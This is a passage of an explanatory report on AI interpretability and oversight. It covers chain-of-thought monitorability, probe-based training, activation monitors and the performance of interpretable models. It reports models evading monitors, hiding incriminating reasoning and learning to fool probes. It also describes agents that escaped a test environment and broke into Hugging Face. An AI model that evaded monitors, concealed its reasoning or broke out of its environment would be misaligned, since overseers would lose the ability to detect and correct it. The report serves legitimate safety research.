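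Zaman and Srivastava replied in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The test may therefore overstate how misleading the reasoning is, but a developer looking for the hint still wouldn't find it in the text.

Reading more of the reasoning doesn't always help a monitor. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, and 51% when given the full reasoning as well. The monitor may have classed some violations as acceptable because the reasoning gave a plausible explanation, but OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the result or give the number of records. The institute also warned that models from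 the same family may share blind spots. Other experiments have found that reasoning text helps monitors catch problems they would otherwise miss, so its value seems to depend on the monitor and the task.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that chain-of-thought monitoring misses some misbehaviour, but argue that developers should protect it. Part of their case is that a transformer computes each token through a fixed number of layers, so on hard tasks that need a longer series of steps, the model has to write some of its reasoning as text and read it back. They call this opportunity for monitoring fragile, because nothing guarantees that the text will stay in plain language or that future models will need it. They ask developers to consider how their training and design decisions affect it.

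The clearest danger arises when the grader sees the chain of thought and penalises bad intentions. The model can then improve its score by giving up the misbehaviour or by no longer writing about it. Training rewards both equally, but the second hides the misbehaviour without stopping it. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 therefore include hiding the reasoning from automated graders, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers can still read the reasoning and use it as a check, but it is only partly independent because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding one may change the other.

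Companies have found this rule hard to follow. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for several released models. It found no clear loss of monitorability (how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour), but could not rule out subtler effects. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by Redwood Research, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and noted that Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake.

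In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. It hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers should also have to show that they would detect any reasoning by the model about subverting their control.

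This would be difficult to show for OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. The company found no sign of hidden messages in the text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The lower count is encouraging, but if the flags depended on reading the reasoning, poorer detection could explain part of the drop.

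Astra also has much more control over its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI measured how well models follow instructions to change their chain of thought and concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. According to later figures in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9% when their reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. This ability doesn't show that a model would use it to deceive anyone, but it removes one reason to trust the chain of thought.

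### Models that reason without text

A model can also become harder to monitor by doing more of its reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss could solve more problems without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. Both measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

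A looped transformer sends activations through the same layers more than once. A 60-layer model that uses each layer twice performs 120 layers of calculation before producing the next token. It can then complete a longer series of steps without writing anything down, which weakens the argument that hard reasoning must appear in the text. Astra reportedly uses this design. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that called chain of thought fragile.

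Cost pushes developers in the same direction. Inc. Russia, reporting on OpenAI's research, says a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but its long reasoning takes more computation and time, which adds up over millions of requests. Extra training might recover some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports improvements in three models with degraded reasoning after training that rewarded text informative about the model's own output. This training used no monitor, so the models could not learn to satisfy one.

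OpenAI has also begun to monitor activations during training, a method that doesn't depend on written reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors.

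In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through the new system, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay was an easier test than a new incident because OpenAI already knew what had happened. The system faced a harder test in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. It flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

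## Using a model's internals to steer its training

When developers find a warning sign in a checkpoint, they can stop the run, change the data or the reward, and try again. Some researchers would rather use such findings during the run to control what the model learns at each step. The interpretability company Goodfire calls this intentional design. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for a set period whatever the temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature and adjusting the heater. Goodfire wants interpretability tools to do the same for training, by showing what each example would teach the model in time to change it.

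A developer could then give feedback in ordinary language, such as a request to stop talking like a pirate, and software would turn it into changes to particular parts of the network. In a more ambitious version, a language model with a written constitution would review every training example and select what the network learns from it. That is still a proposal. Goodfire says its current methods can shape only fairly simple behaviours, and it expects most of the early benefit to come after pretraining, when a model has already formed most of its concepts.

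### Splitting a gradient into labelled features

Goodfire's main example is a text that does basic arithmetic in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which shows how the loss would change if each activation moved slightly. Each feature gets a score:

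score = average over all tokens of z × (d · g)

Here z is the feature's strength at a token, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient at that token. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

In an invented example, a text has two tokens and a network has two activations. At the first token, a pirate feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has a strength of 2, and the loss gradient is (−1, −1). The inner product of the direction and the gradient is −1.4, and multiplying it by the strength gives a score of −2.8. The feature is inactive at the second token, so its average score is −1.4. An arithmetic feature with direction (1, 0) is active only at the second token, with a strength of 3 and a gradient of (−2, 0). Its score there is −6, so its average is −3. Strengthening either feature would lower the loss, so training on this text would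 tend to teach both.

In Goodfire's real example, the list also included features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic.

Goodfire calls this way of reading gradients "somewhat hacky". A feature that is inactive throughout the text scores zero, even if training is about to make the model use it. The score also describes changes to activations, whereas training changes weights, and one weight can affect many features. The scores therefore indicate what the model is likely to learn, but they don't fully describe the update.

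### Why removing a direction fails

An obvious way to keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate speech is to subtract the pirate part of the gradient before the weights change:

g′ = g − (g · d)d

At the first token, this turns (−1, −1) into (−0.16, 0.12), which is perpendicular to the pirate direction. But the training text is still in pirate speech, so the model can lower its loss by predicting pirate words. According to Goodfire, the model eventually learns another way to express the concept. Superposition probably makes this easier, since a large network has many directions nearly perpendicular to the one removed.

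Goodfire's principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent. Preventative steering fits this principle. Developers add the unwanted direction to the activations during training, instead of removing it, and stop adding it afterwards. Suppose the model gives a pirate word a probability of 10%, which is a loss of 2.3. If the added direction raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.1, and the weights have little left to learn about pirate speech. The arithmetic errors remain, so training still corrects them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) calls this explaining away a concept, because the added direction accounts for the concept in place of the weights.

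Goodfire admits that a developer could solve the pirate problem by rewriting the data. Intentional design would be more valuable for lessons nobody noticed in the data, but a tool can show those lessons only if it has a feature for them.

### Where internals can enter training

Neel Nanda, who led the grokking study and works at Google DeepMind, set out the options the same month in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026):

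- **In the loss.** Developers add a probe's score to the loss and calculate the gradient through the probe. The gradient shows how to change each activation to lower the score, including changes that merely fool the probe.
- **In the reward.** During reinforcement learning, a probe's score raises or lowers the reward for each attempt. The model gets no gradient through the probe, so training has only the scores to work with.
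- **In the activations.** Developers add a direction while the model trains, as in preventative steering, or remove one.

Developers can also retrain the probe or other tool regularly as the model changes, whichever of these methods they use.

Nanda thinks internals could help specify goals that are hard to judge from outputs, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not only because the model knows someone is watching. He also sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, because both use an imperfect stand-in for what developers want.

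### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. It sometimes teaches the model more than developers intended. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a model fine-tuned to give dangerous advice about extreme sports may start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

Casademunt, Nanda and others introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to control this kind of generalisation. Riché, Tan and colleagues explain in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) that the method removes a set of directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations, during both prediction and the gradient calculation. The model therefore has to learn the task without using those directions.

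This differs from Goodfire's failed example because the model has another way to fit the data. A model could fit examples of bad sports advice by becoming generally malicious or by learning a narrow habit of giving bad sports advice. If the directions for malice are unavailable, the narrow habit still lowers the loss. In the pirate texts, every answer is in pirate speech, so nothing fits as well as learning to talk like a pirate. Nanda argues that an intervention must be very robust if the model can only do well by breaking it. If there is an acceptable alternative, the intervention only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to learn. He says concept ablation "seems to somewhat work" for this reason.

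Riché and colleagues compared concept ablation with other methods in nine experiments on five families of models. Each dataset taught a wanted trait, such as answering in French, together with an unwanted one. On average, concept ablation was worse than the best methods at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one. The best methods used the researchers' own inoculation adapters, small sets of extra weights that carry the unwanted trait during training and that developers remove afterwards. The results varied widely between experiments, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

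The results depend on the choice of concept as well as the method. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports that blocking features related to data artefacts while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, improved its predictions. Blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The developer needs to know which associations are wrong, like the doctor who corrects the asthma term in an additive model.

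### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire's most detailed experiment uses probes in the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact, in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The procedure was as follows:

1. The model wrote long answers to factual questions. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the claims and used web search to label the false ones.
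2. The researchers trained one probe to locate claims and another to estimate whether each claim was false.
3. When the probes flagged a claim, the model reviewed it and chose to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Two further probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the error. The reward was this estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processed text written by the model being trained. Because the copy's weights never changed, the model being trained could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations.

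The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but much of that reduction came from running probes alongside the model rather than from changing its weights. The 58% figure depends on generating 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose the best. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 31% without any reinforcement learning.

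Rewarding the model with probes cost Prasad and colleagues about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps, while using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost an estimated $344,064. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve simply by saying less. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini also graded the final answers, so the evaluation may contain some of the same errors as the training labels, though the researchers checked samples by hand.

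The reward probes chose corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's. This is encouraging, because training could have made the probes useless on the trained model. But the test covered only one training run, and Prasad and colleagues say more training might change the result.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) also uses a frozen copy, to reward a model for generating suitable practice tasks. The paper warns that an accurate probe can still be useless as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to every task the model generates, because the model then has almost nothing to learn from.

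Running a probe on a frozen copy of the model makes the probe safer because it then scores only the text the trained model writes. The reward depends on how the frozen copy represents an answer, not on how the trained model arrived at it. The method can teach a model to correct its mistakes, but it can't directly reward the trained model for having the right reasons, which was part of Nanda's case for using internals.

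### Losing the held-out check

Many safety researchers want to keep interpretability out of training so they can use it as a final test. They worry that once training optimises a measure, it will stop measuring what it used to, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique".

Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers in 1,000, and a probe catches 90 of them. Developers then train the model to lower the probe's score, and the probe flags only five answers. If the probe is still as good as before, the model now gives about six deceptive answers. But the model might still give 100, of which the probe now catches only five. The developers can't use the same probe to tell which has happened. In experiments, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking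 During RL*, found that models can learn to evade both probes and language-model judges, sometimes in ways that also weaken judges not used in training.

OpenAI hides written reasoning from its graders for a similar reason. But a commenter on Nanda's post argued that internals are a special case, because developers have nothing else to check if training distorts them. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check the reasoning, and if training distorts the reasoning, they can check the internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, it may just be hidden there too.

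Keeping a tool out of the loss and the reward doesn't remove this pressure entirely. A developer who repeats training until a model passes an audit is also selecting for models that pass. But choosing the best of eight runs applies far less pressure than thousands of updates computed to lower a probe's score.

### Training with one tool and testing with another

Goodfire acknowledges the tension behind this objection and suggests using separate tools for training and testing. Training tools run at every step, so they must use little compute, and sparse autoencoders and transcoders would suit. The final test runs only once and can use more compute, so developers could use activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations, and AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model.

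Checking a model with different tools from those used to train it works only if the tools have different weaknesses. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If training moved a concept into a form that breaks this assumption, several tools could fail together. Goodfire is more optimistic about activation oracles because they can read more complicated representations. But it calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

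Nanda similarly replies that interpretability includes several techniques, so a non-linear probe might still work where a linear one fails, and an activation oracle might work where both fail. He doesn't claim to know that they would, and gives this uncertainty as a reason to do the experiments.

### Whether to retrain the probe

Nanda is more worried about tools that developers retrain during the run. If a probe stays fixed, he expects researchers can probably train a new one on the finished model. But if developers keep replacing the probe, training rewards the model for becoming hard to read with any probe, not just the current one.

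*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this directly. Its researchers, at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, put probes in the loss and compared fixed probes with ones that they updated after every change to the model. A positive probe score z indicates harmful or dishonest text. For a single probe, the loss at each token is:

probe loss = max(0, 1 + z)

A score of 0.5 gives a loss of 1.5, and a score of −1 or lower gives zero. A second term in the loss penalises the model for drifting from its original answers to ordinary requests.

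Fixed probes barely reduced harmful answers, but updated probes reduced them substantially. Updated probes also made Qwen3-14B, an openly available reasoning model, more honest on a test that pressures models to contradict their stated beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several, with no loss of general ability.

The researchers then trained fresh linear probes on the finished models. For dishonesty, these probes ranked a random dishonest example above a random honest one 98 to 99% of the time, compared with 99% for the original model. For harmfulness, the figures were 85 to 90%, compared with 88 to 89% for the original model. In this experiment, at least, retraining did not have the effect Nanda feared.

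The high scores offer limited reassurance about audits, because the researchers fitted the fresh probes to labelled examples from existing datasets. The scores show mainly that the models still distinguished dishonest text from honest text, which a model could do while concealing its own dishonesty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also does not establish what would happen under stronger optimisation.

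In the harmfulness experiment, one trained model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The selected models explicitly refused harmful requests at most 1% of the time, and many of their other answers were garbled. The probe penalised harmful content but provided no signal for what a good answer would look like. After the honesty training, by contrast, the model's answers stayed coherent.

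### Choosing what the data teaches

Developers can also act before training starts. In a follow-up to Goodfire's essay, Bhalla and colleagues studied preference data, pairs of answers with one marked as better. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active in the preferred answers, and predicted that training would strengthen them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions closely matched the changes after training (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58). Using the same method, they also found examples of complying with unsafe requests in a widely used open dataset, and the model trained on it scored lower on safety.

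After finding an unwanted lesson, developers can remove the examples that teach it, account for it with a prompt or an added direction, or correct the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures the unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an answer full of emojis gets a reward of 5 and a plain one gets 4.5. If s is 2 for the first answer and 0 for the second, and λ is 0.5, the corrected rewards are 4 and 4.5, so training favours the plain answer. Bhalla and colleagues altered the data for 5% of prompts to teach habits such as bringing goblins into answers. All these approaches could reduce the habits, but removing individual tokens worked less well for broad traits such as overconfidence.

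Some of these approaches are riskier than others. If developers use the original model to filter the data before training, no step directly rewards the new model for changing its activations to get a better reading. Correcting the reward with a probe on the model being trained reintroduces that risk. To reduce it during reinforcement learning, Wong and colleagues recommend dropping the attempts that a probe flags instead of penalising them. In a medical chat task, combining this with easier training problems and a more sensitive probe reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the incentive for it, with a small loss of accuracy. Similar changes helped only slightly in a biography-writing task.

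Critics of the gradient approach object that developers would have to identify and interpret every component of an update correctly. If they block only the components they understand, the model can still learn the unwanted lesson through the others. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, so some of the update will always lack a label. The objection is weaker when the model can learn an acceptable alternative, as in concept ablation, because the model is then less likely to learn a way around the intervention.

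### Whether there is a dependable check to lose

Nanda also questions how useful the held-out check is. In February 2026, he wrote that he trusted no existing lie detector and that the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards were "experimental and non-load-bearing". Anthropic's later cards make the second remark somewhat dated, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November, still says it is unclear whether current methods are suitable for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. A weak check may still improve, though, and developers who train against it now could lose a better one later.

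Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. It announced a new funding round the same month as its essay, and it employs the researchers behind the hallucination work. The commenter who defended held-out detectors feared that AI companies would adopt any useful method unless someone first proved that it hid bad behaviour, and feared that Goodfire might sell them such a method. Another commenter expected Goodfire's investors to want profits from frontier training. Nanda doubted that profiting from frontier training was the company's main plan, since there are only about five potential customers and each could develop the methods itself. Under its later agreement with OpenAI, Goodfire also helps check frontier models while it promotes tools for shaping them.

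## Whether built-in interpretability costs performance

Building interpretability into a model, unlike using its internals to steer training, changes the model's design and could make it perform worse. The size of the drop depends heavily on the kind of data, so a result from loan records may not hold for text.

### Tables of data

The best-known comparison is Rudin's, in which a three-rule list predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS. This is a good reason to doubt the value of COMPAS, but COMPAS is one commercial product, and somebody might build a more accurate black-box model from the same records.

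*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities, such as the number of days late. When the task was to predict a category, it was harder to tell in advance which method would do best.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) compares readable models with black-box ones on the regression problems in PMLB, a public collection of datasets. The EBM had a better average rank than XGBoost, a popular black-box program that adds up the predictions of many decision trees, but the paper still describes a gap between the readable models and the black-box group. Average ranks also don't show the size of the differences, since a model that is 0.1% worse on every dataset gets the same rank as one that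 is 20% worse.

*XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1 scores for seven classification datasets, which it labels with two-letter codes. Macro F1 penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. A perfect score is 1. The simple readable models below are logistic regression and a decision tree. XNNTab is a neural network that predicts from sparse-autoencoder features.

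| Dataset | Best black-box model | Better of the two simple models | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

On five of the datasets, the better simple model was within about 0.04 of the best black-box model. On CO it was 0.10 behind and on GE 0.19, which is a serious loss. XNNTab almost closed the gap on GE but not on CO. The paper classes XNNTab as fully interpretable, though that depends on how well people can describe the features it learns. The comparison doesn't include an EBM, which might have done better than the two simple models.

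The choice of readable model can matter more than the choice between a readable model and a black-box one. On CA, logistic regression scored 0.358 and the decision tree scored 0.932.

### Why some tables favour black-box models

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy on datasets where the outcome depends mainly on combinations of inputs, but they remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

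An invented example shows why the loss in accuracy is often small. A lender records three warning signs, and every combination of them is equally common. Borrowers with all three signs pay eight days late, and everyone else pays on time. The best additive model with one term per sign predicts four days for the first group. If the lender adds terms for pairs of signs, that prediction rises to seven days, and the model is never wrong by more than one day for any borrower, even though it has no term for the three-way interaction.

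Now suppose borrowers pay late if they have one sign or all three, and on time if they have none or two. Then no single sign or pair of signs gives any information about the outcome. An additive model with pairs can do no better than predict the average for everyone, while a decision tree that checks each sign in turn is always right. The tree is easy to read, so the lender could switch to it without using a black box.

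Real datasets usually fall between these cases. Rudin argues that noise narrows the performance gap between glass-box and black-box models. Images and text are among the hardest data for glass-box models because a single pixel or letter means very little, so a model has to learn from combinations of many inputs.

### Fixed and growing costs

Language models therefore need some other kind of built-in interpretability, and the known versions have drawbacks. Sparse weights require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. A strict concept bottleneck can discard information that its concepts don't cover. In their survey of built-in interpretability, Gao and colleagues call the drawbacks of making a model's representations match human concepts an "alignment tax".

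Developers of large models need to know whether this performance penalty grows with the model. Suppose an ordinary language model reaches a loss of 3.0 in a small training run and 2.4 in a run with 1,000 times as much computation. A readable model with a fixed penalty might reach 3.1 and 2.5. One with a growing penalty might reach 3.1 and 2.8, gaining only half as much from the extra computation. Developers couldn't tell the two readable models apart from the small run alone, because both reach 3.1.

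Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace each weight with a curve that people can plot, may fall further behind ordinary networks as the models or their inputs get larger. Gao and colleagues cite work by Hou and colleagues in which they often did worse at these larger sizes.

### Guide Labs' scaling study

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, claims that its design has no growing performance penalty. Its researchers trained four families of models for *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026. Two were autoregressive models, which predict one token after another. The other two were diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens and can work on several at once. Only one family of each type had a concept module.

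The module sits just before the step that scores possible tokens. It splits the model's activations into 33,732 concepts named in advance, 101,196 unnamed concepts learned during training, and a residual that holds whatever is left. Each token's score is the sum of these three contributions.

Within each pair of families, the rest of the network was identical. All the models used the same training text, learning rate and batch size. For each of four computation budgets, the researchers trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that the total computation stayed about the same. They found the size with the lowest loss at each budget, then fitted a curve to the results.

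However, the ordinary models had budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, while the models with concepts had somewhat larger ones, from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰. Guide Labs raised the budgets for the models with concepts because the concept module makes up most of a very small network. It accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, but only 4% at 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs claims to cover three orders of magnitude of computation, but the highest budget listed in the paper is only about 50 times the lowest.

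### What the offset measures

Guide Labs concludes that the concept module causes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". The offset it reports is a change in the exponents of the fitted curves. For the lowest loss at each budget, the curve is:

loss = a × Cᵏ

Here C is the computation, a is a constant, and k determines how quickly the loss falls. The fitted values of k were:

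| Type of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

For the autoregressive models, ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For the diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%.

In the earlier example, the two losses stayed 0.1 apart. Here the exponents differ, so the gap changes with scale, in favour of the models with concepts. Taken literally, the curves imply that these models would eventually be better than ordinary ones, but Guide Labs doesn't claim that. It thinks the curves are too steep because the module handicaps the smallest models, and this handicap fades as the models grow.

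These runs do not show what happens once the handicap is gone. The researchers also estimated the loss each model family would approach with unlimited computation. For autoregressive models with concepts, the estimate was 1.19, with a 90% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.6. For diffusion models with concepts, the interval ran from about 0.1 to 2.5. The study found no sign of a growing penalty over the range it covered, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule one out at much larger scales.

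Guide Labs also tested its curves on a larger model, Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model with concepts. Its training took 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times the largest budget in the study. A curve that was fitted only to the small models and included a minimum loss predicted a loss of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, which is 0.11 nats higher. (A nat is the usual unit of loss, and an increase of 0.11 lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 10%.) A simpler curve without a minimum was off by 0.47 nats.

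The 0.11 measures how well the small models with concepts predicted a large one. That is a good forecast for such a long extrapolation, but it doesn't show how much performance is lost to interpretability. Measuring that loss at 8 billion parameters would require comparing Steerling with an otherwise identical model trained on the same text without the module.

### What the residual saves

The residual is probably much of the reason the loss in performance is small. Because it holds everything the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to the original activations. The module can therefore describe part of what the model computes without discarding the rest.

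Guide Labs tried removing the residual, the part left unexplained, from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The loss rose sharply and stayed high. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short passage from four options, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Since guessing would score 25%, the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The company kept the residual, partly because it didn't know how this drop in performance would grow at larger scales. The evidence that built-in interpretability reduces performance only slightly therefore applies only to a model that keeps the residual.

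The study also doesn't measure what a developer would gain or lose by switching from an autoregressive model to a diffusion model, because it tests only the effect of adding a module to a given type of model. Guide Labs preferred diffusion partly for interpretability. A model trained on masked text learns what missing information looks like, so researchers can measure the effect of removing a word.

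### How Steerling compares with other models

Guide Labs says that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The first column below gives each model's average score on seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. The second leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The third gives the average score on six tests for versions of the models trained to follow instructions. All figures are percentages.

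| Model | Seven tests | Without GSM8K | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other six models average 57.8% on the seven tests, and Steerling scores about 11% below that in relative terms. This matches the claim, but only because the average combines two weak models with four much stronger ones. Steerling beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek by a few points and trails the other four by 8 to 16 points.

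Steerling leads the two weaker models only because of GSM8K, and without that test it scores below every other model in the table. After the main training run, Guide Labs trained Steerling on a further 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code, which helped raise its GSM8K score from 14.0% to 44.4%. Steerling is further behind among the instruction-trained versions, where it scores 26% below the average of the other five.

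The choice of tests and comparison models affects the result too. Guide Labs chose open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, none released later than early 2025. It took their scores from published reports, so the tests may not have been run in the same way. For example, OLMo 2 scores 79.8% on the science test ARC-Challenge, while the others score between 45% and 54%. This gap may partly reflect a different test format. The main comparison also leaves out two coding tests on which Steerling scored 8.5% and 11.0%.

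The concept module may not be responsible for Steerling's low scores. Steerling was trained with less computation than its stronger rivals, and Guide Labs made mistakes in training it. One mistake was masking more and more of the text as training went on. Steerling's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before the company corrected the problem. The main training run also included little mathematics or code. These differences make the benchmark table weak evidence about whether interpretability reduces performance, and the controlled comparison of small models is better evidence.

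Steerling is also far from the frontier. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, roughly four times as many as Guide Labs used for Steerling. Steerling's training stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show how the concepts would hold up under the reinforcement learning that the most capable models undergo.

### Guide Labs' own measures

The most surprising claim in the study is that the models became more interpretable as they grew. Guide Labs used four measures, and all of them improved with computation in both types of model:

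- Concept loss measures how accurately the module identifies named concepts in new text.
- Independence loss measures how much the named and unnamed concepts overlap.
- Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts rather than the residual.
- Concept alignment is a rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words that a concept makes more likely match its name.

The company defined these measures for its own design. Training directly minimises the first two and pushes the third in the right direction, so all three should improve with more training. The fourth is more independent because no training step targets it. However, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the language model that gives the ratings, also tagged the original text and named the concepts, so its ratings may be biased towards its own labels. In a small check of 34 concepts, eight human annotators rated the model's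 names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people 3.50.

Steerling had a concept contribution of 0.876 before instruction training. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show that named concepts explained almost 88% of the model's predictions. It also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. Suppose named concepts add 5 to a token's score, unnamed ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution would be 9/10, or 90%, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

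Progress was uneven even by these measures. Independence loss rose sharply in the last third of Steerling's main training run, fell in the next stage, and then rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training. Guide Labs reports that the 1.55 was better than the 2.16 it had predicted from computation alone. However, it was worse than a second forecast of 0.62, which was based on the number of parameters and tokens.

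### Costs that benchmarks miss

Benchmark scores don't measure the work of making a model readable. On tabular data, some of that work is computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* finds that methods that search for sparse models take significantly longer to train, and calls this an "interpretability tax". Benchmark scores also don't measure some benefits of readable models, such as helping engineers find data errors, as happened in Rudin's manhole project.

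For Steerling, much of the extra work was labelling. Guide Labs could not find a large enough library of concepts, so it built one:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages and produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were different.
2. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that didn't make sense.
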